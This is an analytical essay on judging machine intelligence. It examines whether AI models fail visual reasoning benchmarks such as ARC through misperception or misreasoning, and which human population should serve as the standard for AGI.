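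A separate reason for caution about successes is an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, recounted in Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, that one difficult feat is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. A program that finds a tumour may be unable to explain the scan to the patient or notice that the scan belongs to someone else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical critique of the usual scale from narrow to general to superhuman AI, notes that the scale already ranks a narrow system as subhuman even when it excels at its task.

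The rule is harder to apply to tasks that mix seeing with inference. A radiologist may recognise a shadow at a glance and then reason about what it means for a patient with a particular history. A machine could earn credit for the reasoning but not the recognition. Reading a clock is also hard to classify. Most adults do it at a glance, but a child who is learning has to work out what each hand stands for. Perception tasks are defined by how people solve them, and a machine may have to work out the time as the child does.

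### Image recognition and the AI effect

Until about 2013, computer vision was a standard example of an "AI-complete" problem, one thought to require general intelligence, and many researchers would have found it odd to exclude it as evidence of intelligence. Websites used CAPTCHAs, small tests such as reading distorted letters, to tell people from programs. Neural networks then improved quickly, and developers soon claimed human-level results on ImageNet, although the best-known human baseline rested largely on one annotator. Today few people would call a phone intelligent because it sorts photographs by face.

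Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating its solution as evidence of intelligence. This is called the AI effect, and a popular saying describes it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". It happened with chess, speech recognition and reading printed text. If people redefine intelligence after every success, no machine can ever meet the standard.

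In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this charge against people who doubt that language models are intelligent. They object to hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and call them "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist.

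Turing had anticipated the pattern in 1950. He compared the mind to an onion: people explain one of its operations mechanically, decide that it was not the real mind and strip it off like a skin. They may go on until they reach a last skin with nothing inside. (He admitted that this was meant to encourage belief and was not a convincing argument.)

The reply is that the achievement taught researchers something about the task. They had assumed that recognising objects required general intelligence because the creatures they knew to be good at it, especially people, had many other abilities. Then engineers built classifiers that could label photographs and do nothing else. Chollet makes a similar argument about chess. The classifiers' mistakes also suggested that they did not recognise objects the way people do. Firestone mentions one that labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow, and many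 that labelled a cat with the skin texture of an elephant "elephant". Part of this difference came from their training, though. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture did not indicate the object, the networks relied on shape and labelled the cat correctly.

This view is right that image recognition doesn't require general intelligence, since a narrow system can do it. But it goes too far if it means that people use no intelligence when they recognize images. A calculator can do long division without understanding it, but a child may still need some understanding to learn it.

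Whether someone moved the standard depends on what they said beforehand. Turing excluded pictures from his test in 1950, and Legg and Hutter published a definition without sense organs in 2007, when machines still recognised objects poorly. Neither changed the standard to deny machines credit. A researcher who called vision AI-complete in 2005 and dismissed it as evidence of intelligence in 2015 did change the standard. New evidence may have made that change reasonable, but the researcher should then say which tasks do require intelligence before a machine solves them.

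### Acting in surroundings one cannot take in

The main objection to leaving out perception is that an agent must know its surroundings to act intelligently in them. A household robot that mistakes a glass door for an opening will walk into it, however well it plans. Many of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected support this objection. The psychologist David Wechsler's definition includes the ability to deal effectively with one's environment, and the engineer James Albus's includes acting appropriately in an uncertain environment. Legg and Hutter also criticise tests that give the solver nothing to act on, because they think success in the real world requires being more than "an insightful spectator".

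Defenders answer that the robot's poor sight makes it less useful, not less intelligent. They can cite two other definitions in the same collection. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which allows for other parts, such as eyes and hands. David Poole, a computer scientist, wrote that an intelligent agent makes appropriate choices "given perceptual limitations". By that standard, one should judge the robot by what it does with the information it gets, just as one would judge a driver in thick fog by whether they slow down.

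This is a good answer to the objection, but the fog example also shows its limit. The driver knows that the view is bad, whereas a model that misreads a blurred picture and reports the result with full confidence has made a second mistake by failing to allow for its own poor sight. An agent that noticed the problem could ask for a better picture or say that it wasn't sure. Poor sight doesn't excuse the second mistake, so even people who don't treat perception as evidence of intelligence have reason to count that mistake.

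The answer also limits what its defenders can claim. If usefulness and intelligence are separate, showing that a machine is intelligent doesn't show that it can do a nurse's or an electrician's work. A developer who excludes vision from the test can't use the result to predict how well the machine will do jobs that require vision.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides can accept that a failure caused only by bad input is not evidence of bad reasoning, and that skill at one kind of recognition, like skill at chess, doesn't establish general intelligence.

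Both sides have reason to check the human baseline, because people also misread pictures and miss things in plain view. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. A machine's visual errors are surprising only if people tested under the same conditions don't make them.

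The remaining disagreement is mostly about tasks in which seeing and reasoning are hard to separate. Chalmers and his colleagues held that choosing how to describe a scene is part of thinking. If they are right, removing perception from a test also removes some of the intelligence. Researchers can look for evidence on a particular puzzle by having one system describe the picture and another find the rule, then checking which step produces the errors.

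## Whether failures on visual puzzles come from seeing or from reasoning

A machine that fails a visual puzzle may have misread one of the pictures, or it may have read them all correctly and missed the rule. If it would have found the rule but for the misreading, researchers speak of a perception bottleneck. The final score doesn't separate the two causes, and a short calculation shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose a puzzle has n images. A model reads each image correctly with probability s and, once it has read them all correctly, finds and applies the rule with probability r. Its chance of solving the puzzle is

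success = s^n × r

An ARC puzzle with three example pairs and one test grid has seven images. The model below reasons well, with r = 0.9.

| Chance of reading one image correctly | Chance of reading all seven | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.80 | 21% | 19% |

The reasoning is equally good in every row. A model that reads 95 percent of images correctly but finds the rule only 27 percent of the time could also score 19 percent, and nobody could tell the two models apart by their scores alone.

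The formula assumes that misreadings are independent, but a model that confuses two shapes will probably confuse them in every image that contains them. In the extreme case, where the model reads either all seven images correctly or none, s = 0.8 gives 72 percent instead of 19. The formula also assumes that any misreading makes the solver fail, although a solver can sometimes recover the rule from the examples it read correctly. The formula therefore probably overstates how much misreadings lower accuracy, but small reading errors still add up over a puzzle with many images.

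### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure failures of seeing separately from failures of reasoning. People find an ARC puzzle easy as a coloured picture and much harder as rows of numbers, even though the rule is the same. This led the researchers to suspect that vision-language models have a similar difficulty with pictures.

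In one experiment, models received the same puzzles in two ways. In the one-stage version, a model gets all the images and answers. In the two-stage version, a model first describes each image without seeing the others, so it can't work out the rule by comparing examples and include it in a description. A model then gets the descriptions and the original images and tries to solve the puzzle.

The experiment used three benchmarks. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler rules. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings, one sharing a concept that the other lacks, and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees six scenes in which objects either activate a board or don't, and then says whether a new set of objects would activate it or that the evidence isn't enough to tell.

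| Benchmark | Model | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The gains are all between 11 and 13 points, but what they show depends on how much guessing would earn. Guessing earns almost nothing on Mini-ARC, so GPT-4o actually solved two and a half times as many puzzles. Bongard-LOGO has two possible answers, so guessing earns 50 percent, and the model went from about a quarter of the way between guessing and a perfect score to nearly halfway. ACRE has three possible answers. If each question is scored separately and the answers are about equally common, guessing would earn about a third, so LLaVA-1.5's improved score of 34.5 percent was only about chance.

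The more impressive result came from replacing only the describing model on ACRE. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 still solved the puzzles, the score rose from 34.5 to 82.5 percent. GPT-4o working alone in one stage scored 93 percent. Better descriptions closed about 82 percent of the gap between the two models, which is hard to explain unless LLaVA-1.5 could already do most of the inference.

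The swap covered only ACRE, whose scenes are easy to describe because they consist of a few objects and the state of a board. The four set-ups also leave out the reverse pairing, in which LLaVA-1.5 describes the scene and GPT-4o solves the puzzle. That pairing would have shown how far a better reasoner can make up for poor descriptions.

### Where the errors went

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Their four categories were misreading an example, missing the rule, misreading the test image, and applying the rule wrongly. The table merges these into reading errors and reasoning errors.

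| Benchmark and set-up | Puzzles | Solved | Reading error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, one stage | 50 | 6 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 50 | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, one stage | 100 | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 100 | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 in one stage | 50 | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 in two stages | 50 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o describing for LLaVA-1.5 | 50 | 41 | 0 | 9 |

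The paper attributes about 80 percent of failures to perception. That is a fair count of first errors, but eliminating perception errors might not remove 80 percent of the failures. When a model misreads an example, we can't tell whether it would otherwise have found the rule, so the count leaves out reasoning errors it would have made after reading the example correctly. Some of these appeared on Mini-ARC when GPT-4o worked in two stages. It made 15 fewer perception errors but solved only 7 more puzzles, and its reasoning errors rose by 8.

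The same rows give a rough value for r. In the two-stage version of Mini-ARC, GPT-4o read 26 puzzles without error and solved 13 of them. With so few puzzles, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 68 percent. If it is near 50 percent, GPT-4o would fail about half of Mini-ARC even with perfect reading, and more than half if the puzzles it misread also have harder rules. On Bongard-LOGO, it solved 73 of the 87 drawings it read correctly, or 84 percent. Perception was probably the main limit on Bongard-LOGO, while on Mini-ARC the model was weak at both perception and reasoning.

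These labels are also reliable only if the model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer. A model may misname a shape in its explanation but still use the right one, or describe a picture correctly but answer without using that description.

### What else the two-stage version changes

Wang and colleagues write that any gain from having the same model work in two stages can come only from better perception. That claim is too strong, because the two-stage version also changes other things.

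The researchers told the describing model to attend to features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. They did this deliberately because they hypothesise that these benchmarks favour human perception, and the instructions supply what people bring to the puzzle. But if Chalmers, French and Hofstadter are right that choosing a description is part of thinking, some of the abstraction has moved into the first stage. Although the describing model is never given a second image, the people who wrote its instructions knew that rules in such puzzles are usually about objects, and a description in terms of objects leaves the solver less to work out.

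The two-stage model also writes more before it answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so the extra writing might help by itself. A fair control would let the one-stage model write as much about the images before it answers.

Finally, the describing model handles one image at a time. Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *The Percept-V Challenge*, found that models have trouble keeping several images apart. Putting a solved example before each question usually helps a language model, but here it lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. With three examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 51 percent to 21.5. The models often mixed details of the examples with details of the picture in the question. An ARC puzzle consists of examples followed by a test image, so a model could fail in this way even if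 it reads every picture correctly on its own. Such a failure is not obviously one of seeing or of reasoning, but if describing the images separately reduces it, the improvement would be counted in the experiment with descriptions as better perception.

The results also apply only to puzzles that a model receives as pictures. ARC Prize has often given models the grids as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta, although its prompt contained no colour key. ARC Prize took this as a sign that the model's training had included ARC data. The case also shows that a model can be tested on ARC without processing an image, and misreading an image cannot explain its failures in such a test.

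### Tests of perception alone

Another approach is to test sight with as little reasoning as possible. BLINK (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early example for vision-language models, includes questions such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People scored 95.7 percent, and GPT-4V, then among the best models, scored 51.3 percent. Guessing would score 38.1 percent. GPT-4V's chance-corrected score was therefore 0.23, where 0 is guessing and 1 is the human baseline.

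A model may have been trained on photographs similar to those in a test, so Ghosh and colleagues used programs to draw the images for Percept-V. The benchmark has 30 kinds of task, with 200 images for each. Tasks include counting circles, sorting lines by length and naming the shapes along a path. Sixteen college students and the models answered the same random selection of questions.

| Tested on the same questions | Accuracy |
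|---|---|
| Students | 95.43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 68.71% |
| o4-mini | 56.83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.81% |
| GPT-4o | 31.94% |

Low image resolution doesn't explain the gap. Doubling the size of the images raised GPT-5-mini's average across skills only from 54.8 to 55.6 percent, while halving the size lowered it by about 14 points. But the tasks require reasoning as well as perception. One is to find the shortest path through a maze, and another is to work out how many circles to move so that both sides of a line have the same number.

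Models' accuracy falls steeply as the number of objects in a picture grows. The first version of *Can Multimodal LLMs Solve the Basic Perception Problems of Percept-V?* (Ghosh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) took this as a sign that the models had not really learned to solve the tasks, because the principle is the same for a small picture as for a large one. The revised version attributes the decline to limited visual capacity.

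The formula at the start of this section suggests a simpler explanation. If an answer counts only when every item in it is correct, a model that reads each object correctly 98 percent of the time will get 98 percent of the pictures with one object right and 67 percent of those with twenty, even though its ability to read each object is the same.

The task with the worst results shows how large this effect can be. The model sees some coloured shapes and a list of 20 colour names, and must say whether each colour is present. Students got 90 percent of the questions right and the best model 6.67 percent. If errors on the 20 colours are independent, the students judged about 99.5 percent of individual colours correctly and the model about 87 percent. The model still sees much worse than people do, but the gap is about 12 percentage points per colour, compared with 83 per question.

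#### Information that reaches the model but goes unused

Percept-V also gives a hint about whether misreadings arise in the vision encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, or in the language model that works from those numbers. Ghosh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 60,000 extra examples of their tasks. When they adjusted only the language model, accuracy rose from 18.1 to 82.6 percent. The encoder must already have been passing on most of the information these tasks need, but the language model had not been using it.

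The trained model had not become better at visual tasks in general. Its score on CV-Bench, a set of visual questions about real photographs, fell from 73.9 to 58.9 percent. Still, the result complicates the excuse that a model failed only because it misread the puzzle. That excuse assumes the fault is in the encoder. If the information gets through the encoder and the language model fails to use it, the fault is in the part of the system that is also supposed to do the reasoning.

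Most of the models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have followed. The scores are good evidence of how perception can fail, but they don't reliably indicate how often it fails in a model released this autumn.

### Correct answers from misread pictures

A model can misread a picture and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) collected 150 diagram puzzles like those in IQ tests and added to each a question about what the picture shows, such as how many triangles it contains. They then checked the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on these puzzles among the models they tested. It had misread something in the picture in 29 percent of its correct answers, and its reasoning was free of errors of any kind in only 54.8 percent of them.

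Some of these misreadings may have involved details that didn't matter. But the finding means that a correct answer doesn't prove correct seeing, just as a wrong answer doesn't prove bad reasoning. It also shows that the formula is fairly often wrong to assume that a misreading leads to a wrong answer.

Kanade and Ganu built a larger benchmark of 2,612 questions that test perception alone. Fifteen people averaged 95.83 percent. The paper's summary says the top models averaged below 50 percent, but its results show Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 56 percent on flat drawings and 53 percent on three-dimensional scenes. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers set the range of difficulty by finding the point at which GPT-4o began to fail often. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had used the point at which people fail.

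A side experiment by Kanade and Ganu shows how easily the effect of a question's format can be mistaken for a finding about vision. GPT-4o correctly answered 23.2 percent of questions about counting shapes when it had to give a number, and 41.8 percent when it could choose from a list. Kanade and Ganu conclude that the model exploits cues in the options, but guessing might be enough to explain the difference. If there were four options, a model that knew the answer 23.2 percent of the time and guessed at random otherwise would score about 42 percent.

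Compared with answering directly, reasoning step by step in words helped models on tasks that are easy to describe, such as where things are in a grid. It often hurt on tasks that depend on an overall impression, such as finding the exact match for a group of shapes among slightly altered versions, because the model reasoned from its own inaccurate description. In a related test, models had to redraw the picture as code before answering, which generally failed to help or made the answers worse.

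This matters for the experiment by Wang and colleagues because it means that turning pictures into words can itself affect the results. Coloured blocks on a small grid are easy to describe accurately. With pictures that are hard to put into words, a two-stage test could lower the score of a model that perceives them correctly, and a researcher might wrongly blame its reasoning.

### Games in which the model could read the screen

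ARC Prize holds that perception is not what limits models on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It wanted the benchmark to test reasoning, which is one reason the games wait for the player's move and don't require quick reactions. As evidence that it succeeded, ARC Prize cites a test in which it hired researchers to build harnesses, showed them only three of the public games, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set.

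In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with the Duke harness. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent either way. Neither game was among the three that the harness's builders had seen. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that reading the frames is not a limiting factor, since the model can win once it has the right strategy. The paper also concludes that a hand-built harness doesn't carry over reliably to new games.

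For TR87, there is a strong argument that Opus 4.6 did not fail because of perception. With the harness, its score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent, and good advice about strategy would hardly have done that if the model had been unable to make out the screen. The argument depends on the harness supplying advice and not a tidier version of the screen, because a harness that summarises the objects does some of the perceptual work for the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can present the game as raw images, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what changed since the last move, and that the benchmark leaves this choice open.

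BP35 is harder to interpret. The score of zero in both conditions could equally mean that the model couldn't read the screen or that it read the screen but had a useless strategy. The harness test therefore shows only that perception was not the limit in some games, whereas ARC Prize claims this for the whole benchmark.

Results from newer models support the foundation's view, though. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games changed the model's memory, not its view of the screen. A test that sorts failures only into seeing and reasoning would misclassify failures of memory.

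*Schema* (2026) describes a harness in which a model builds an explicit account of a game's rules and checks it against the moves it has already made. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 revised its account of which piece on the screen was active. The revision improved its predictions for the current level, but the new account matched only 65.2 percent of what had happened earlier in the game, down from 97.7 percent. With a check against such revisions, which the paper calls certification, the final account reproduced 99.6 percent of the history.

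People make this mistake too, when they explain what is happening now and forget that the explanation contradicts what happened ten minutes ago. The model had seen the earlier moves but failed to keep its hypothesis consistent with them, and better vision wouldn't fix that. The paper, which also tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness.

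### A network that treats ARC as a vision problem

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a 2025 paper by Hu, Cy and colleagues, went furthest in the other direction and used no language model. Its system places the grid on a larger canvas, treats it as an image and learns to turn the input image into the output image, using a kind of network common in computer vision. Before it answers a puzzle, it trains briefly on that puzzle's examples. It solved about 60 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI.

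The paper partly supports the view suggested by its title, that ARC measures visual perception. A system with no language or knowledge of the world did well once it had a suitable way of representing pictures, so some of language models' trouble with ARC probably came from how they represent a grid. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as agreeing with their work.

But the network also has to infer a different rule for every puzzle from a handful of examples, which it does by adjusting itself during the brief training. Most people would call this reasoning, whatever kind of network does it. The result therefore fits the view of Chalmers and his co-authors at least as well, since the same network does both perception and rule-finding, and nobody can identify a boundary between them. And because the system was built for ARC, its success doesn't explain why a general model such as GPT-4o fails.

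### An experiment for a current model

Researchers could separate failures of seeing from failures of reasoning without a new kind of benchmark. A program could generate ARC-style puzzles that are new to every model and whose images have known contents. Researchers could then give a current model the same puzzles in several forms.

| What the model receives | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| All the images together | Misreading, mixing up images, choosing a poor description, missing the rule |
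| Its own transcription of each image, made one at a time | Misreading, choosing a poor description, missing the rule |
| The exact grids as numbers | Failing to recover shapes from numbers, choosing a poor description, missing the rule |
| An exact list of the objects in each grid, written by the program | Missing the rule |

The program can check the transcriptions cell by cell, so they directly measure s, the share of images the model transcribes correctly. The score on exact object lists estimates r, the share of puzzles the model solves when it doesn't have to read the images. The researcher can use s and r to predict the model's score on the images and compare it with the actual score. If the model transcribes 95 percent of the images correctly and solves 90 percent of the puzzles from object lists, it should solve about 63 percent of the seven-image puzzles from pictures (0.95⁷ × 0.90).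 An actual score of 40 percent would mean something else is going wrong, such as the model mixing up the images. A score well above 63 percent would mean its misreadings cluster in a few puzzles or often don't affect the answer.

The model should have the same limit on reasoning in every condition, or gains from extra reasoning could be mistaken for better perception. In games like those in ARC-AGI-3, its memory settings should also stay the same. People should solve the puzzles in the same forms as the model, including rows of numbers, because a model that does worse than people on pictures but better on numbers has a different weakness from one that does worse on both.

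The last row of the table has a problem, because whoever writes the program decides what counts as an object, and a well-chosen list can give away much of the solution. The researcher should therefore write two accurate lists for each puzzle, only one of which suits the rule. For the square with a blue edge and a black inside, one list would mention a frame around a space and the other would mention four bars. A model that finds the rule from the frame but not from the bars can use the rule when given the right description, but it can't get from an accurate description to a useful one. Chollet would count that against its intelligence, and it would be hard to blame the failure on perception, since both lists are accurate.

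## The average person, the expert or anyone at all: which human sets the standard

Even if a test separated seeing from reasoning perfectly, someone would still have to decide which people the machine has to match. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI in the early 2000s for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Some researchers use the typical adult as the standard, some use people trained in each skill, and others require the whole range of what human beings can learn to do.

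### The typical educated adult

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school (the equivalent of American high school). They sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They exclude children and adults with less education because they also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

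The schooling rule changes the standard only a little, at least in the United States. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites census figures showing that 9 percent of Americans aged 25 and over had no high school diploma in 2022, and 37 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Even if the excluded 9 percent were the worst at some task, the median of the remaining adults would be at only the 54.5th percentile of all adults. The "well-educated adult" in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues could set a much higher standard. If it means someone with a degree, and graduates were the best 37 percent at the task, their median would be at the 81.5th percentile.

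Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. In their protocol, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party audits both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty, and the ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

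Under the framework, a system below the median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want to investigate further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

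The framework came without scores for any model. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google DeepMind is working with academics to fill them.

The best argument for using the average person as the standard is that it fits what most people mean by "as clever as a person". They probably imagine an ordinary adult, not a Nobel laureate. Researchers can also measure this standard by recruiting a sample of ordinary adults and publishing their scores.

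### Percentiles of people who have the skill

An ordinary adult is a poor yardstick for many tasks, because most adults can't do them at all. A translation program that beats the typical American at Finnish may know twenty words. Morris and colleagues therefore measure performance only against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They rank systems by level:

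| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

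Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator program. A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. These models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. A 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, which therefore don't describe current models.

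A level is more demanding when fewer people have the skill. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, so the median of skilled adults is close to the median of all adults. Suppose that 1 in 100 adults can read Latin. A machine at the median of that group outperforms 99.5 percent of all adults, but it gets the same label, Competent, as a machine that converses about as well as the typical adult. The label is useful to someone who wants a translator, but less useful for comparing the machine with people in general, because each task uses a different comparison group and nobody belongs to all of them.

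### Any skill that a person can learn

ARC Prize's working definition of AGI is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This definition doesn't depend on what a particular adult knows. Morris and colleagues quote a similar one from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2015 that AGI can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human and is not specialised for particular ones.

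The definition concerns learning, and most people could have learned any one of surgery, Finnish, carpentry or tax law to a useful level if they had started early enough. The standard therefore doesn't demand a superhuman machine, even though nobody has mastered all four. People could learn much more than they know, and defenders of this standard can argue that this broader range is what makes human intelligence general. A machine that had many skills but couldn't learn new ones would lack that generality.

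The definition still needs a reference group. People learn at very different speeds, and some never get far in mathematics or music however long they practise. "As efficiently as a human" could mean as efficiently as the median beginner or as a prodigy. If the machine must match the fastest learner in every field, the standard is superhuman.

### Whether matching one individual is enough

In their Nature comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that the stricter standards are unfair because no individual meets them. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and assume that individual people have general intelligence. In their view, general intelligence therefore can't require perfection, because everyone makes errors, even in their own speciality. It also can't require the ability to do every cognitive task, which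 no one has, or revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They also see no reason why an intelligent system has to work the way a human brain does.

The remaining criteria are breadth, meaning ability in several domains, and depth, meaning more than superficial ability in each. Chen and colleagues judge the evidence in tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that frontier language models have reached the first two tiers. They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so asking more of a machine is a double standard.

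Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in 2023, before the results now used to support it. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared the chatbots of the day with ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was already general-purpose even though later machines far outperformed it. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough without reliable performance, and put those chatbots at the Emerging level.

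Chen and colleagues also reject learning efficiency as a requirement. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet would reply that it confuses the skill with the ability to acquire it. If the faster learner went on to learn Go, law and Finnish at the same pace, most people would call that player more intelligent. The two sides disagree about what "intelligence" means, so further test scores can't settle the question.

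### The replies

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objected that the comment excuses machines from mastering every discipline because no human has done so, even though no human has their memory, data or energy supply either. The reader expected that a person with those resources would do at least as well, and suggested comparing machines with humans given the same energy and space. This would be a sensible measure of efficiency, but it would make intelligence depend on energy use, so a slow machine that used a lot of energy would be rated unintelligent even if it proved every theorem put to it.

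In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the claim of a double standard. Like Chollet, he used the example of a look-up table, which could give all the right answers without any intelligence if it were large enough. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they have brains like ours and no table to consult. On this view, asking for more evidence from a machine isn't bias. This is close to Brooks's argument that one difficult feat is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. The argument is weaker against a long and varied record, unless the machine was built to produce one.

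Another philosopher, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the same discussion. In their comment, Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, yet when critics point to human tasks that require a body, they call the objection anthropocentric. They also cite Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example shows that a person can be highly intelligent without much movement, but movement is still something humans do. The word "almost" in their definition therefore has no clear meaning until they say which tasks count as cognitive.

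*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, expands on a short reply the three published in Nature. They argue that benchmark results don't show flexibility in the real world, and that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the term's meaning. As evidence that the same answers can come from different processes, they cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident ratings. This is a weakness in the models, but it is a difference in behaviour, so a better behavioural test would detect it.

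The term had both demanding and modest definitions early on, so the charge that it has become weaker is only partly right. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who first used it in 1997, meant systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel's 2007 book required self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Good test results alone would not satisfy either definition. But Legg and Goertzel's early phrase about tasks that people can typically do is more modest, and it is close to the definition Chen and colleagues start from.

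Other critics don't think that matching any human's behaviour would be enough. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict the next piece of text, and in his view this known mechanism explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. But by the same reasoning, a complete explanation of the brain would remove the reason to call people intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, roughly the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can reject the conclusion whichever human sets the standard.

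### One machine, several verdicts

Consider a hypothetical machine that outperforms 95 percent of Google DeepMind's adult sample in nine faculties but only 30 percent in learning.

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Above the median adult in all ten faculties | Fails because of learning |
| At the median of skilled adults on most tasks | Depends on how rare the skills are |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as the typical person | Fails |
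| As broad and deep as an individual with general intelligence | Passes, on the argument of Chen and colleagues |

The second verdict depends on how many adults have the skill. If 10 percent have it, and all of them outperform everyone else, a machine at the 95th percentile of all adults is at the median of the skilled ones. It would be above that median for more common skills and below it for rarer ones. The machine would therefore rate Competent or better on a test of everyday tasks but not on a test of specialist work.

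Real models have received equally mixed verdicts. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57 percent on a scale where only 100 percent counts as AGI. Four months later, Chen and colleagues declared that current language models were generally intelligent. Models had improved in the meantime, but the different standards alone could produce this disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues subtract points for every gap in a fixed list of abilities, whereas Chen and colleagues accept gaps if a model's overall record is broad and strong enough.

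### The person who is average at everything

Very few people reach the median in every faculty, so a standard that requires this does not describe an average person. If ten faculties are unrelated, a person has a one-in-two chance of reaching the median in each, and the chance of reaching it in all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

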